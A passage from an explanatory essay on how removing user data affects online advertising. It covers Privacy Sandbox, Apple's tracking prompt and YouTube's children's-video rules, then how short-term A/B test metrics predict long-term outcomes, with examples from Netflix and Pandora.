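For advertisers that did use them, the tools seem to have worked better. Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu (2024) studied the experiment from the advertiser's side in *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*. AdExchanger summed up their findings in the headline *PAAPI could be as effective for retargeting as third parties cookies* (PAAPI is the Protected Audience tool). Johnson told AdExchanger that more advertisers would have adopted the Sandbox if Google had removed cookies. The CMA's review was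 less favourable. According to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*, no outside tester found that the tools closed more than half of the gap in overall measures such as publisher revenue.

The Sandbox also made ads load more slowly. Three outside tests found that loading times rose by 19%, 115% to 152%, and about 200%. Some people scroll past or leave before a slow ad appears, and Gu and colleagues found that publishers in the Sandbox group delivered 2.9% fewer impressions. That drop alone would cancel much of the benefit of a small rise in prices.

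A more serious problem with all these tests is that an advertiser who finds one group of users less attractive can spend the money on another. Suppose Chrome's traffic consists of 100 equal slices and the shoe shop spends $10 on each. Google removes cookies from one slice, and the shop moves $3 of its spending there to the other 99, so publishers' revenue from that slice falls by 30%. If Google removed cookies from all 100, the shop would have no better slice to move to and might still spend the full $1,000. In that extreme case, the experiment would show a 30% loss even though a real ban would cause none. However, publishers would still lose money under a real ban if the shop moved its spending to a social network or a search engine.

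Older tests showed larger losses. In 2019, Google removed cookies for a random part of the traffic to 500 large publishers, and their revenue from the affected users fell by an average of 52%, and by 62% at news sites. The loss was probably smaller in 2024 partly because publishers had more of their own data and identifiers to offer advertisers, and Google left these in place when it removed the cookies. However, the two tests covered different publishers.

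None of these revenue figures measures how well the ads worked. When a cookie disappears, the shoe shop may bid less because it can no longer tell that Ana likes running, which makes the ad less useful, or because it can no longer tell whether she bought the shoes. The publisher's revenue falls in both cases, even though in the second the ad may be selling as many shoes as before.

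## What happened when rules removed data: Apple's tracking prompt and YouTube's children's videos

Google's cookie tests took data from a small share of Chrome users, so advertisers could spend their money on everyone else. YouTube's 2020 change to its treatment of children's videos and Apple's 2021 tracking prompt applied to every video or app they covered, and companies had months or years to adjust. But neither company chose at random who would lose data, so researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards.

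### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. Suppose some shoe shops rely on Meta's ads and others on search ads. The table shows invented figures for pairs of shoes sold per month, before and after a rule that affects only Meta's ads.

| Shops | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on Meta | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
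| Rely on search | 800 | 880 | +80 |

Sales at the first group fell by 100 pairs. But the other shops grew by 80 pairs, and if the first group would have grown by as much, it lost 180:

$$\hat\delta=(900-1{,}000)-(880-800)=-180$$

This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe how the first group would have changed without the rule. Researchers usually check that the two groups moved together beforehand, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. They also have to choose whether "the same amount" means the same number of pairs or the same percentage. If both groups would have grown by 10%, the first would have reached 1,100 pairs, so the loss is 200.

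The rule must also have no effect on the comparison group. If 40 of the 80 extra pairs were sold to customers who would otherwise have found a shop through Meta, the search shops would have grown by only 40 pairs without the rule. The real loss to the first group would then be 140 pairs, not 180.

### Clicks on Meta's ads after Apple's prompt

*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,442 advertisers from September 2020 to October 2022. Many ran some Meta campaigns optimised for purchases and others optimised for clicks. Apple's prompt cut off many of the purchase records used as labels in the purchase campaigns, but Meta still recorded every click itself. The researchers could therefore compare the two kinds of campaign within the same advertiser.

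The main outcome was the click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click. After the prompt was introduced, this rate fell by 0.52 percentage points in purchase-optimised campaigns relative to click-optimised ones, a 37% drop from a starting rate of 1.4%. The two kinds of campaign had moved together before the prompt, which supports the comparison.

The 37% fall is relative to click-optimised ads. In an earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024), Aridor and Che also compared purchase-optimised ads with their own past and found that their click-through rate had fallen by only 7.7%. Most of the 37% therefore seems to come from click-optimised ads getting more clicks, although the two calculations used different sets of advertisers. The 37% is the right measure of the damage if whatever helped those ads would also have helped the purchase-optimised ones,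 but it is too high if Meta had improved only its click models. Universität Hamburg's press release about the final version, *New insights into data protection and e-commerce* (2025), reports that purchase-optimised campaigns got 36.6% fewer clicks after the prompt, which is easy to misread as a simple before-and-after fall.

The click-through rate is also only a proxy for how well ads work. Aridor and Che defend it by arguing that people click less on less relevant ads. That is plausible, but these campaigns were meant to produce purchases. At Digitec Galaxus, the model trained on purchases raised sales while slightly reducing clicks, so fewer clicks do not necessarily mean fewer sales. The researchers used clicks, as an ad network does when it falls back on them, because the prompt did not affect how Meta counted them.

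Apple's tracking prompt affected how Meta counted purchases. The cost per recorded purchase rose by about 50%, including a jump about six weeks after the launch, when Apple had begun urging people to install the update. The timing is good evidence that the prompt caused the rise. But the rise doesn't show that ads had become less effective, because the cost per recorded purchase also goes up when fewer purchases are recorded. Meta had also started filling gaps in its data with modelled conversions, so the later figures are partly estimates.

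Studies of consent rules have the same difficulty. Cheyre (2024) cites research by Goldberg and colleagues, who found that recorded page views and revenue fell at EU websites after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Some of the missing visitors may have stayed away, while others may have visited but refused to let the site count them.

### The revenue of shops that relied on Meta

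A shop's own sales records avoid this problem. For their June 2024 draft, Aridor and colleagues collected revenue data from online retailers that used Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website traffic. They split the retailers into two equal groups by the share of revenue that came from Facebook and Instagram visitors in the year before the prompt, then compared the groups over the following 18 months.

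The estimated loss of revenue differs between versions of the paper. The June draft reports that revenue fell by 39% at retailers that relied more on Meta, relative to the others. The coefficient in its main table works out at 37%, which is also the figure in the abstract of a later draft by Aridor and colleagues. The published version of *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* gives a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method. The range is better to cite because an 8% loss is still serious but much smaller than a 40% loss.

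The draft's main estimate was already highly uncertain. It was a change of −0.463 in the logarithm of revenue, with a standard error of 0.165, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 13% to a loss of about 54%.

A loss of 37% is also hard to explain for a typical retailer. The median retailer in the draft got about 1% of its revenue from visitors who came directly from Facebook or Instagram, and about 24% from people on Apple's mobile devices. Even a retailer that lost every iPhone customer would usually lose less than 37% of its revenue. These shares understate Meta's role, because someone may see an ad on a phone, then later search for the shop by name and buy on a laptop. Losing data on iPhone purchases could also make Meta's model worse at choosing ads for everyone else. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers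 Plummet*, a summary of the final version, puts dependence on Meta much higher, at about 60% of traffic for small firms and 30% for large ones, possibly because it uses a different measure or sample.

Another likely reason is that averaging logarithms gives great weight to collapses. Suppose that nine shops out of ten are unaffected and the tenth loses 99% of its revenue. The average change in the logarithm is

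$$0.9\times\ln(1)+0.1\times\ln(0.01)\approx-0.46$$

which converts to a "37% loss", although most shops lost nothing. The draft's results by size fit a pattern of this kind. Among retailers with below-median revenue, the estimate converts to a relative loss of about 68%. Among larger ones it is a gain of about 17%, which could be due to chance. The total revenue of all the retailers together may therefore have changed much less than the headline suggests.

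Retailers that rely on Meta may also differ from the rest in ways that mattered in 2021. Many physical shops were reopening after pandemic closures, which could have hurt young online brands more than established retailers. Aridor and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before Apple's prompt. When they let each product category follow its own trend, the estimated loss was somewhat smaller, at about 33% (calculated from the coefficient). Allowing for separate trends helps, but it would not remove a difference between new and established brands in the same category.

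More specific evidence comes from 222 advertisers that sold through Shopify, which provides software for online shops. At shops that spent more of their advertising budget on Meta, orders from new customers fell by about 29% relative to the other shops. Orders from repeat customers fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if Meta had become worse at finding new buyers, since a shop can reach existing customers by email. A general slump in demand would explain it less well.

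### Lost targeting or lost measurement?

The sales data show a real effect on some shops, but not whether the cause was worse targeting or shops cutting their ad spending because their reports showed fewer sales. Either would bring in fewer new customers.

To test how much of the damage came from lower ad spending, Aridor and Che compared shops while holding total ad spending fixed. The estimated fall in overall revenue shrank from about 21% to 14% and was no longer statistically significant, but orders from new customers still fell by roughly a quarter. Lower spending may therefore explain part of the damage, but probably not all of it. The test isn't decisive, because a shop may cut its spending either because its ads have become worse or because its reports make them look worse.

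The same problem complicates comparisons with Meta's randomised experiment. Aridor and colleagues think the experiment probably overstates the effect of Apple's prompt, because Meta kept optimising for purchases with the data it still had instead of switching to clicks. But the prompt also affected inputs and measurement, which the experiment did not change.

### How advertisers and apps adapted

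Advertisers rarely responded to Apple's prompt by switching to optimising for clicks. Before the prompt, about 93% of campaigns in Aridor and colleagues' data were optimised for actions outside Meta's platforms, such as purchases and app installs. Afterwards, the share of spending on campaigns optimised for clicks and similar actions barely changed. Advertisers apparently still preferred to optimise for purchases, even though the purchase data was damaged and the click data was complete.

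Advertisers that relied heavily on Meta moved some money to Google, whose share of their spending rose by 4.8 percentage points relative to other advertisers. TikTok's share did not change detectably. The clearest growth was in Google's display ads, which appear on other companies' websites and, like Meta's ads, can target people by their past behaviour. Aridor and Che found that search ads became more expensive after the prompt, although they had no comparison group for prices. If many shops leave Meta at once, they bid against each other elsewhere, which can push up prices in a way that one shop in an experiment would not.

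Aridor, Hollenbeck and McCarthy conclude in *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* that other ad networks are poor substitutes for Meta, because the losses lasted. That follows if lost targeting caused them, but if shops' reports misled them, some may have left Meta when they should have stayed.

Cecere and Lemaire (2024), in *Have I Seen you Before?*, compared a social network's own forecasts for US ad campaigns aimed at iPhone users with its forecasts for those aimed at Android users. Both targeting efficiency and ad prices fell for iPhone users relative to Android users. Forecasts are weaker evidence than actual campaign results, since the network's model might adjust slowly or wrongly.

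A shop can pay more to win each customer even when ads get cheaper. If the price of 1,000 impressions falls from $10 to $9, but the purchases they bring fall from 0.3 to 0.2, the cost per customer rises from about $33 to $45.

Lower prices also reduce the income of the apps that show the ads. Skiera, in *Economic Impact of Opt in versus Opt out Requirements for Personal Data*, analysed billions of impressions in 19 countries and found that advertisers paid 51% more for impressions on trackable devices. If an untrackable impression is worth 1, the fall in the trackable share of US Apple traffic from 73% to 18% lowered the average value from

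$$0.73\times1.51+0.27\approx1.37\quad\text{to}\quad0.18\times1.51+0.82\approx1.09$$

or by about 20%, close to the 21% loss of revenue that Skiera reports. This assumes that the price gap stays the same when most people become untrackable. The gap might narrow, because advertisers have fewer trackable people to choose instead.

App makers could replace some of this income by charging their users. Kesler (2022), in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, compared more than 580,000 apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's. Paid apps and in-app payments became more common in Apple's store, but the short-run effects were small.

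The prompt may have affected which businesses exist. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, by Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, combined Meta's data on advertisers with US government statistics on industries. It found that greater exposure to the prompt led to lower ad spending and fewer places of business. A one-week experiment could not have shown this. Wernerfelt, one of the five researchers, also worked on Meta's randomised experiment.

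### What competition authorities concluded

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, the first antitrust fine over the tracking prompt, according to Loeve and Foo's report for Reuters. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains that the authority objected to how Apple asked people for permission, not to the asking itself. Apple's prompt did not meet the requirements of French privacy law, so apps had to show a consent request of their own as well. A user could refuse tracking once but had to consent twice to allow it. Apple did not ask for consent in its own apps until the next version of iOS.

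The authority found that this hurt small app publishers most, because they had too little data of their own to replace what they lost. According to Universität Hamburg, the authority also used the findings of Aridor and colleagues to rebut Apple's argument that the prompt had not hurt advertisers.

Apple replied that the prompt is clear, applies to all developers and gives users more control over their privacy, as reported in *Apple Hit With $162 Million Fine Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). Apple has appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, but it has not yet decided the main questions, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

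Italy fined Apple too, in December 2025 (Tsai, 2026, *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*). The German case ended with a redesigned prompt, but Apple still maintains that its original rules complied with competition law (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*). Tsai quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noted that Apple's tracking prompt put the refusal button at the top, while the prompt for Apple's own personalised ads put it at the bottom.

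These decisions affect how far the measured losses apply elsewhere, because the losses resulted from a particular prompt, which may have led more people to refuse than neutral wording would have. The redesigned prompt in five EU countries could provide a useful test if consent rates rise there but not in other countries.

### Children's videos on YouTube

In September 2019, YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020, YouTube stopped personalising ads on every video it classed as "made for kids", even for adult viewers. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, studied the consequences for 5,066 popular American channels. (The title refers to COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy.)

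Before the announcement, 697 of the channels had released only children's videos, 3,772 had released none, and 597 had released both kinds. Johnson and colleagues used the channels with no children's videos as the comparison group. They followed uploads from July 2018 to December 2020, but had view data only from October 2019.

Channels that made only children's videos released 18% fewer videos than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by 20%. The 18% figure comes from the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*. A 2023 draft, summarised in the Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023), gave 13%, which still circulates.

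Quality seems to have fallen as well. The researchers compared video transcripts to find material that channels had reused from their older videos, and found that the share of original videos fell by 9%. Together with the 18% fall in output, this implies about 25% fewer original videos. The share of videos with captions written by a person fell by 28%. Likes per view fell by 9%, but this is the weakest of the three measures, because it would also fall if YouTube showed equally good videos to people less interested in them.

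In 2020, 17.5% of the channels that had made only children's videos released nothing, compared with 5.1% of the comparison group. Channels that had made both children's and other videos could adapt more easily, and 36% of them stopped releasing children's videos. A few may have relabelled videos for 12-year-olds as videos for 13-year-olds, to whom the law does not apply.

The main result for uploads is fairly robust. The estimate hardly changed when Johnson and colleagues compared the children's channels with the same type of channel a year earlier. This check matters because advertisers might have moved money from children's videos to the original comparison channels, which would exaggerate the difference. The result was also similar for 73,354 channels worldwide. The evidence on views is weaker, because the data start only three months before the change and the pandemic began two months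 after it. Views of children's videos recovered briefly in March 2020, when schools closed, and the estimated loss shrank from the autumn for unknown reasons.

### Was it the recommendations or the money?

Versions of the study differ on how much personalisation YouTube removed. The 2024 draft says that YouTube ended "all forms of personalization" for children's videos and rebuilt search and recommendations to work without personal data. The published abstract says only that YouTube "limited" personalisation, citing ads, subscriber notifications and playlists as examples. YouTube's *Features impacted by COPPA* lists those three, plus comments, end screens that promote other videos, and several other features, but does not mention recommendations.

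The list covers only features that disappeared, so YouTube could have kept showing recommendations while using less data to choose them. But it is safer to treat the study as evidence about all the changes together than as a test of an unpersonalised recommender. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the changes to what viewers could do went beyond what the settlement required.

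The loss of ad revenue can explain much of the fall in uploads. One creator gave the researchers data showing that ad prices fell by 73%, and others had seen revenue fall by 60% to 90% when they tried switching off personalised ads. This evidence is anecdotal because YouTube doesn't publish its ad prices. Fewer new videos would lead to fewer views even if recommendations had not changed.

The results by channel size suggest that money was not the whole story. The table covers channels that made only children's videos.

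| Channels, by number of subscribers | Change in videos released | Change in views |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −24% | −36% |
| Largest quarter | −11% | +1.5% (no detectable change) |
| All | −18% | −20% |

The smallest channels lost a larger share of their views than of their output, while the largest kept their views despite releasing less. Johnson and colleagues think YouTube had become worse at matching viewers with less popular videos and sent those viewers to famous channels instead. Alibaba's home page also became more concentrated on popular items when its recommender lost personal data. But the loss of notifications and playlists could also explain the shift on YouTube, since a child can search for a famous cartoon by name but may never find a small channel again without a reminder.

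Johnson and colleagues report that a study by Kircher and Foerderer found the opposite pattern for subscriptions, which rose at less popular educational channels and fell at the others. That study left out channels that had stopped releasing videos. If small channels are the most likely to stop, leaving out those that did would make small channels as a group look healthier. The two studies also covered different countries and subjects, so the exclusion may not explain the whole disagreement.

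Even if worse recommendations caused the entire 20% fall in views, children would not necessarily be worse off. Views measure engagement, and Johnson and colleagues point out that lost views overstate the harm if children find YouTube hard to stop watching. The effect on children also depends on what they did instead, and the study has no data on whether they played outside or watched something worse. The fall in hand-written captions is easier to interpret, because accurate captions help children who are deaf or learning to read.

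## What large collections of A/B tests show about short-term metrics

Even a company that keeps every click and purchase can't observe what users will do next year when it decides whether to launch a change. A recommender team may want to know how a new ranking formula will affect the number of daily users in six months, but it usually has to decide within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests typically last between three days and three months. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run more than 100,000, so they can't keep each one going for six months. They rely on a surrogate, a short-term metric they use to estimate a long-term effect or make a decision about it.

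### When a short-term metric can replace a long-term one

Let $W$ be 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the rest. $S$ stands for their short-term behaviour, $Y$ for the long-term outcome and $X$ for what the company knew about them beforehand. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that $S$ is a valid surrogate if

$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

This means knowing which version a user was given does not help predict the long-term outcome among users with the same background and short-term behaviour. The condition usually requires that the whole long-term effect passes through $S$, and that no unrecorded trait influences both $S$ and $Y$.

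A single metric rarely meets this standard. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term metrics into one prediction of the long-term outcome:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

The company estimates this function from older data that includes the long-term outcome. It then calculates the index for everyone in the new test. If the test assigns versions completely at random, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

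$$\hat\tau=\bar\mu_{W=1}-\bar\mu_{W=0}$$

Suppose that in a music app's old data, each extra day of listening in the first two weeks was associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of still using the app a year later, and each saved playlist with a 1-point higher chance. If a new feed adds 0.3 days of listening per person but reduces saved playlists by 0.1 per person, the index predicts a gain of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points.

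The method makes three assumptions. The new test must assign versions at random, or as good as randomly once the analyst accounts for $X$. The short-term metrics must satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relation between $S$ and $Y$ must be the same in the old data as in the new test, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that the assumptions cannot be checked with the data available at the time of the decision, because the old data lacks the new version and the new test lacks the long-term outcome.

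In one of their examples, the old data comes from informative ads and the new ad is clickbait, so an index based on clicks predicts sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the advertiser's website would probably reduce the error.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and estimated the index from three other sites. With six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and benefits, their estimate came close to the actual nine-year effect on employment. Its standard error was 35% smaller than if they had waited for the long-term results, because the index leaves out the later chance events that make individual careers vary. However, the standard error doesn't include the risk that the method's assumptions are wrong.

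### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, the short-term metric wrongly predicts the direction of the long-term effect. In the earlier wish-list example, this happened because clutter directly put people off buying. The paradox can also occur when a change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term metric, even if raising that metric helps every user.

Suppose half of a music service's subscribers are heavy listeners and half are light. An extra hour of listening in the first two weeks raises a heavy listener's chance of staying for a year by 0.1 percentage points, and a light listener's by 5. The service tests a new feed that suits heavy listeners better and light listeners worse.

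| Subscribers | Hours, old feed | Hours, new feed | Stay a year, old feed | Stay a year, new feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy listeners | 20 | 24 | 90% | 90.4% |
| Light listeners | 5 | 3 | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 12.5 | 13.5 | 75% | 70.2% |

Every correlation is positive: the new feed is associated with more listening on average, and more listening is associated with staying longer among heavy listeners, light listeners and both groups combined. An analyst who fits a line to the old data will find that each extra hour of listening goes with about 2 more points of retention, mostly because heavy listeners differ from light ones. The analyst will forecast a 2-point gain in retention, but it will fall by 4.8 points.

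The service can avoid this mistake if it knows how much each person listened before the test. Past listening then becomes part of $X$, and the index has separate slopes for heavy and light listeners. A service that can't recognise returning visitors has no such history. Losing inputs can therefore invalidate a surrogate that used to work, even if the service still records every hour of listening during the test.

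### Short tests of permanent changes

A training course ends, but a new ranking formula usually stays in place. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard surrogate index is suited to temporary treatments. It estimates the left-hand quantity below, while the company wants the right-hand one:

$$E[Y_{\text{new, then old}}-Y_{\text{old throughout}}]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[Y_{\text{new throughout}}-Y_{\text{old throughout}}]$$

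*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that when Spotify tested personalised podcast recommendations, the effects were large during the test but shrank quickly afterwards and sometimes disappeared. This does not show what would have happened if the recommendations had continued.

Huang and colleagues extend the index by estimating how users' behaviour in one period leads to their behaviour in the next while the new version stays on, then applying that estimate repeatedly to predict later periods. They tested this on two long experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, by hiding the data from later periods and predicting it. The average bias was 59.8% lower than with two simpler forecasting methods, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant.

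### Shared noise in past tests

A company with a large archive of finished tests can compare tests instead of users. It plots each test's estimated long-term effect against its estimated short-term effect and fits a line through the points. The line will usually be wrong, even though random assignment within each test makes this method seem safer than comparing users.

Enthusiasts click more and stay longer. If chance puts slightly more of them in the group with the new version, the test overestimates the new version's effects on both clicks and staying. If chance puts more of them in the other group, the test underestimates both. Across many tests, the two estimates therefore tend to rise and fall together, even if none of the changes did anything. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly reshuffling who had which version in each test. This removes any true effects,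 but a strong relationship still appears.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the error. If each test splits $n$ users equally between two versions, then on average

$$\text{observed covariance of effects}=\text{true covariance}+\frac{4}{n}\,\Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the covariance of the two metrics among individual users. The last term depends on the size of each test, so adding more tests of the same size does not reduce it.

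For example, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulate tests whose true short-term and long-term effects have a correlation of only 0.2. The true effects have a variance of 0.01. The noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation that an analyst would observe is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.01+0.7\times0.02}{0.01+0.02}\approx0.53$$

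If the true correlation were −0.2, as might happen when many of the changes make headlines more like clickbait, the analyst would still observe 0.4 in the archive and so recommend a metric that does harm.

Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix found the same problem in 96 comparisons from the company's real tests. The slope was about 50% steeper when they used one million users from each test than when they used 15 million.

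One remedy is to split each test in two at random. If half A happens to have too many enthusiasts in the new-version group, that has no bearing on half B. The analyst can take the short-term effect $\hat S$ from one half and the long-term effect $\hat Y$ from the other, and calculate the slope as

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat S_A,\hat Y_B)}{\text{Cov}(\hat S_A,\hat S_B)}$$

In the simulated example, this gives the true slope of 0.2 if there are enough tests, compared with 0.53 for the naive line. Dividing by the ordinary variance of $\hat S_A$ instead would still remove the shared noise, but it would make the slope far too flat because that variance includes the noise in half A.

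Another remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. A company can estimate $\Omega$ very precisely from its millions of users, as long as the metrics vary in much the same way from test to test. At Netflix, this correction removed about 63% of the typical bias in the covariance. Sigerson and colleagues cite a related 2026 case study by Day and others at Meta, which uses experiments as instruments to predict long-term changes in new tests. An instrument shifts the short-term metric for reasons unrelated to users' own traits, as random assignment does.

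None of these corrections makes a surrogate valid. If a change also affects the goal in ways that don't involve the short-term metrics, the corrected slope describes, at best, only the part of the effect that occurs through those metrics.

According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix built a new proxy metric from past tests. It used 123 of those tests to check whether launching changes based on the new proxy would have served its long-term goal better than launching them based on the old metric. Netflix adopted the new proxy and has since calculated it for 257 tests.

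### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

Correcting the archive does not remove the noise from the next test. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore judge a proxy by how closely its *estimated* effect in a new test would track the *true* effect on the goal. They define its quality as

$$q=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{effect variance}}}}$$

The alignment $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users. Choosing a proxy again involves a trade-off between bias and variance. The best-aligned metric is the best proxy in a very large test, but a poorly aligned one can be better in a small test if it responds strongly to changes and has little noise.

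Suppose an online shop wants to know which changes bring customers back next year, and can use either clicks or purchases as its proxy. Clicks have an alignment of 0.5 and purchases 0.9. In a test with a million users, the ratio of noise variance to effect variance is 0.2 for clicks and 10 for purchases.

| Test | Quality of clicks | Quality of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users | 0.29 | 0.09 |
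| 1 million users | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 10 million users | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 million users, 30% of purchases recorded | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Purchases become the better proxy once the test has more than about 4 million users. In the last row, 70% of purchase records are lost at random. A test of 10 million users then measures purchases only as well as a test of 3 million with complete records would, so clicks become the better proxy again. The shop would be right to switch to clicks, although they are as poorly aligned with its goal as before.

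Switching from purchases to clicks offsets only part of the damage from the data loss. If the true effects and the noise follow normal distributions centred on zero, the formula from Tripuraneni and colleagues implies that a proxy points in the wrong direction with probability $\arccos(q)/\pi$. That probability is 28% for purchases with complete records. After the loss, it is 36% for purchases and 34% for clicks.

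Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 tests of a large commercial recommender. One of the three candidate metrics moved significantly in about 37% of tests but often disagreed with the long-term metric. Another agreed much better but moved significantly in only 6%. A combination of the metrics, with weights that depended on the size of the test, had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. By the same formula, even the combination would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time, which is a high rate for the best proxy available, though many of those errors would involve effects too small to matter.

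Sometimes the company can observe the goal during the test, but too noisily to rely on it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the estimated effect on the goal, $\hat Y$, with the estimated effect on the proxy, $\hat P$:

$$\hat Z=a\hat P+(1-a)\hat Y$$

The best weight $a$ maximises the expected total gain in the goal if the company launches every change with a significantly positive $\hat Z$. Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with clicks as the proxy and plays as the goal. About 60% of the new versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% on plays. With 5 million users in each group, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, all the weight went on clicks, and with 25 million, about 90% went on plays.

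A rule based only on clicks still beat a rule based only on plays at every test size in the data. But in Chou's simulations, when a change has no effect on the goal, a larger test makes a proxy-only rule more likely to launch it, unless the proxy is perfectly aligned with the goal. This is because a test with more users can detect small, real changes in clicks that do nothing for plays.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

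In the best public check on short tests, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. They checked whether the first 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days.

They used an auto-surrogate, which predicts a long-term metric from earlier values of the same metric. If $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for user $i$ on day $t$, the predicted 63-day average is

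$$\hat\mu_i=\hat\beta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{14}\hat\beta_t\,Y_{it}$$

The weights $\hat\beta_t$ were estimated from the same users' behaviour before the test or from a similar test. The two-week and two-month conclusions agreed in about 95% of cases. No version that would have been launched based on the two-week index was significantly harmful after two months.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so an analyst who declared every change neutral without looking at any data would have agreed with 79% of them. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 86.5% of the two-week results were not significant, so the two-week and two-month conclusions must have differed in at least 7.5% of cases, and agreement could not have exceeded 92.5%.

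The results for successful changes are more useful. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the two-week index, 79% were also significantly positive after two months. But the index missed 35% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile because Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, and two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many tests. Their argument assumes that the company has enough equally good ideas to test and that extra tests cost little.

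The comparison also favours the short test in two ways. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it, so a change whose effect vanished on day 15 would still raise the "long-term" outcome. And 63 days is not very long, since a subscriber who slowly loses interest may not cancel for a year.

### Twenty-one months at Pandora

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much longer test, which the online radio service Pandora ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, from three breaks an hour with one ad each to six breaks with two ads each, and kept them there. Almost 35 million people took part, including a large control group.

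More ads reduced listening from the start, but the effect took 12 to 15 months to stabilise. By then it was about three times as large as in the first month. In a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, the effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilise (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023, *Personalized Versioning*).

The direction of the effect never changed, so a one-month test would have passed a check for sign reversals, but it could still have led to the wrong decision. Suppose a change raises revenue per listener by 1% and reduces the number of listeners by 0.5% in the first month. The change looks profitable at that point, but if the loss of listeners later triples to 1.5%, it loses money even though neither effect has changed sign.

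People mostly responded by listening less often or giving up Pandora. Only about 18% of the fall in listening came from fewer hours on the days when people listened. A platform that could measure sessions but not recognise returning listeners would have missed most of the harm.

Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They applied standard statistical methods to data on the 18 million listeners in the control group, who received different numbers of ads for ordinary commercial reasons.

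| Method | Estimated change in listening for each extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for past listening, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for different regions and age groups | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. One reason is that Pandora limits how often a listener hears the same ad, so people who listen all day use up the ads available to them. They therefore hear fewer ads per hour, which makes it look as if fewer ads caused them to listen more. Observational data also suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them, presumably because some people paid to avoid the ads.

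These methods estimated the effect of ads directly, without a surrogate, but a surrogate index built from ordinary user data has the same weakness. People with a lot of free time listen more this week and are more likely to be listening next year, but making someone listen more this week doesn't give them more free time.

### What the industry's experts agree on

*Evaluating for the Long Term*, published in August 2026, grew out of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. They largely agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones. They also agreed that a simple short-run version of the goal, such as the effect on daily users after a week, is often hard to beat. Elaborate indices are harder to explain, and managers stop trusting a number if nobody can explain why it changed. The evidence includes the Netflix study and an older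 report from Microsoft, where researchers looked for tests with a significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none.

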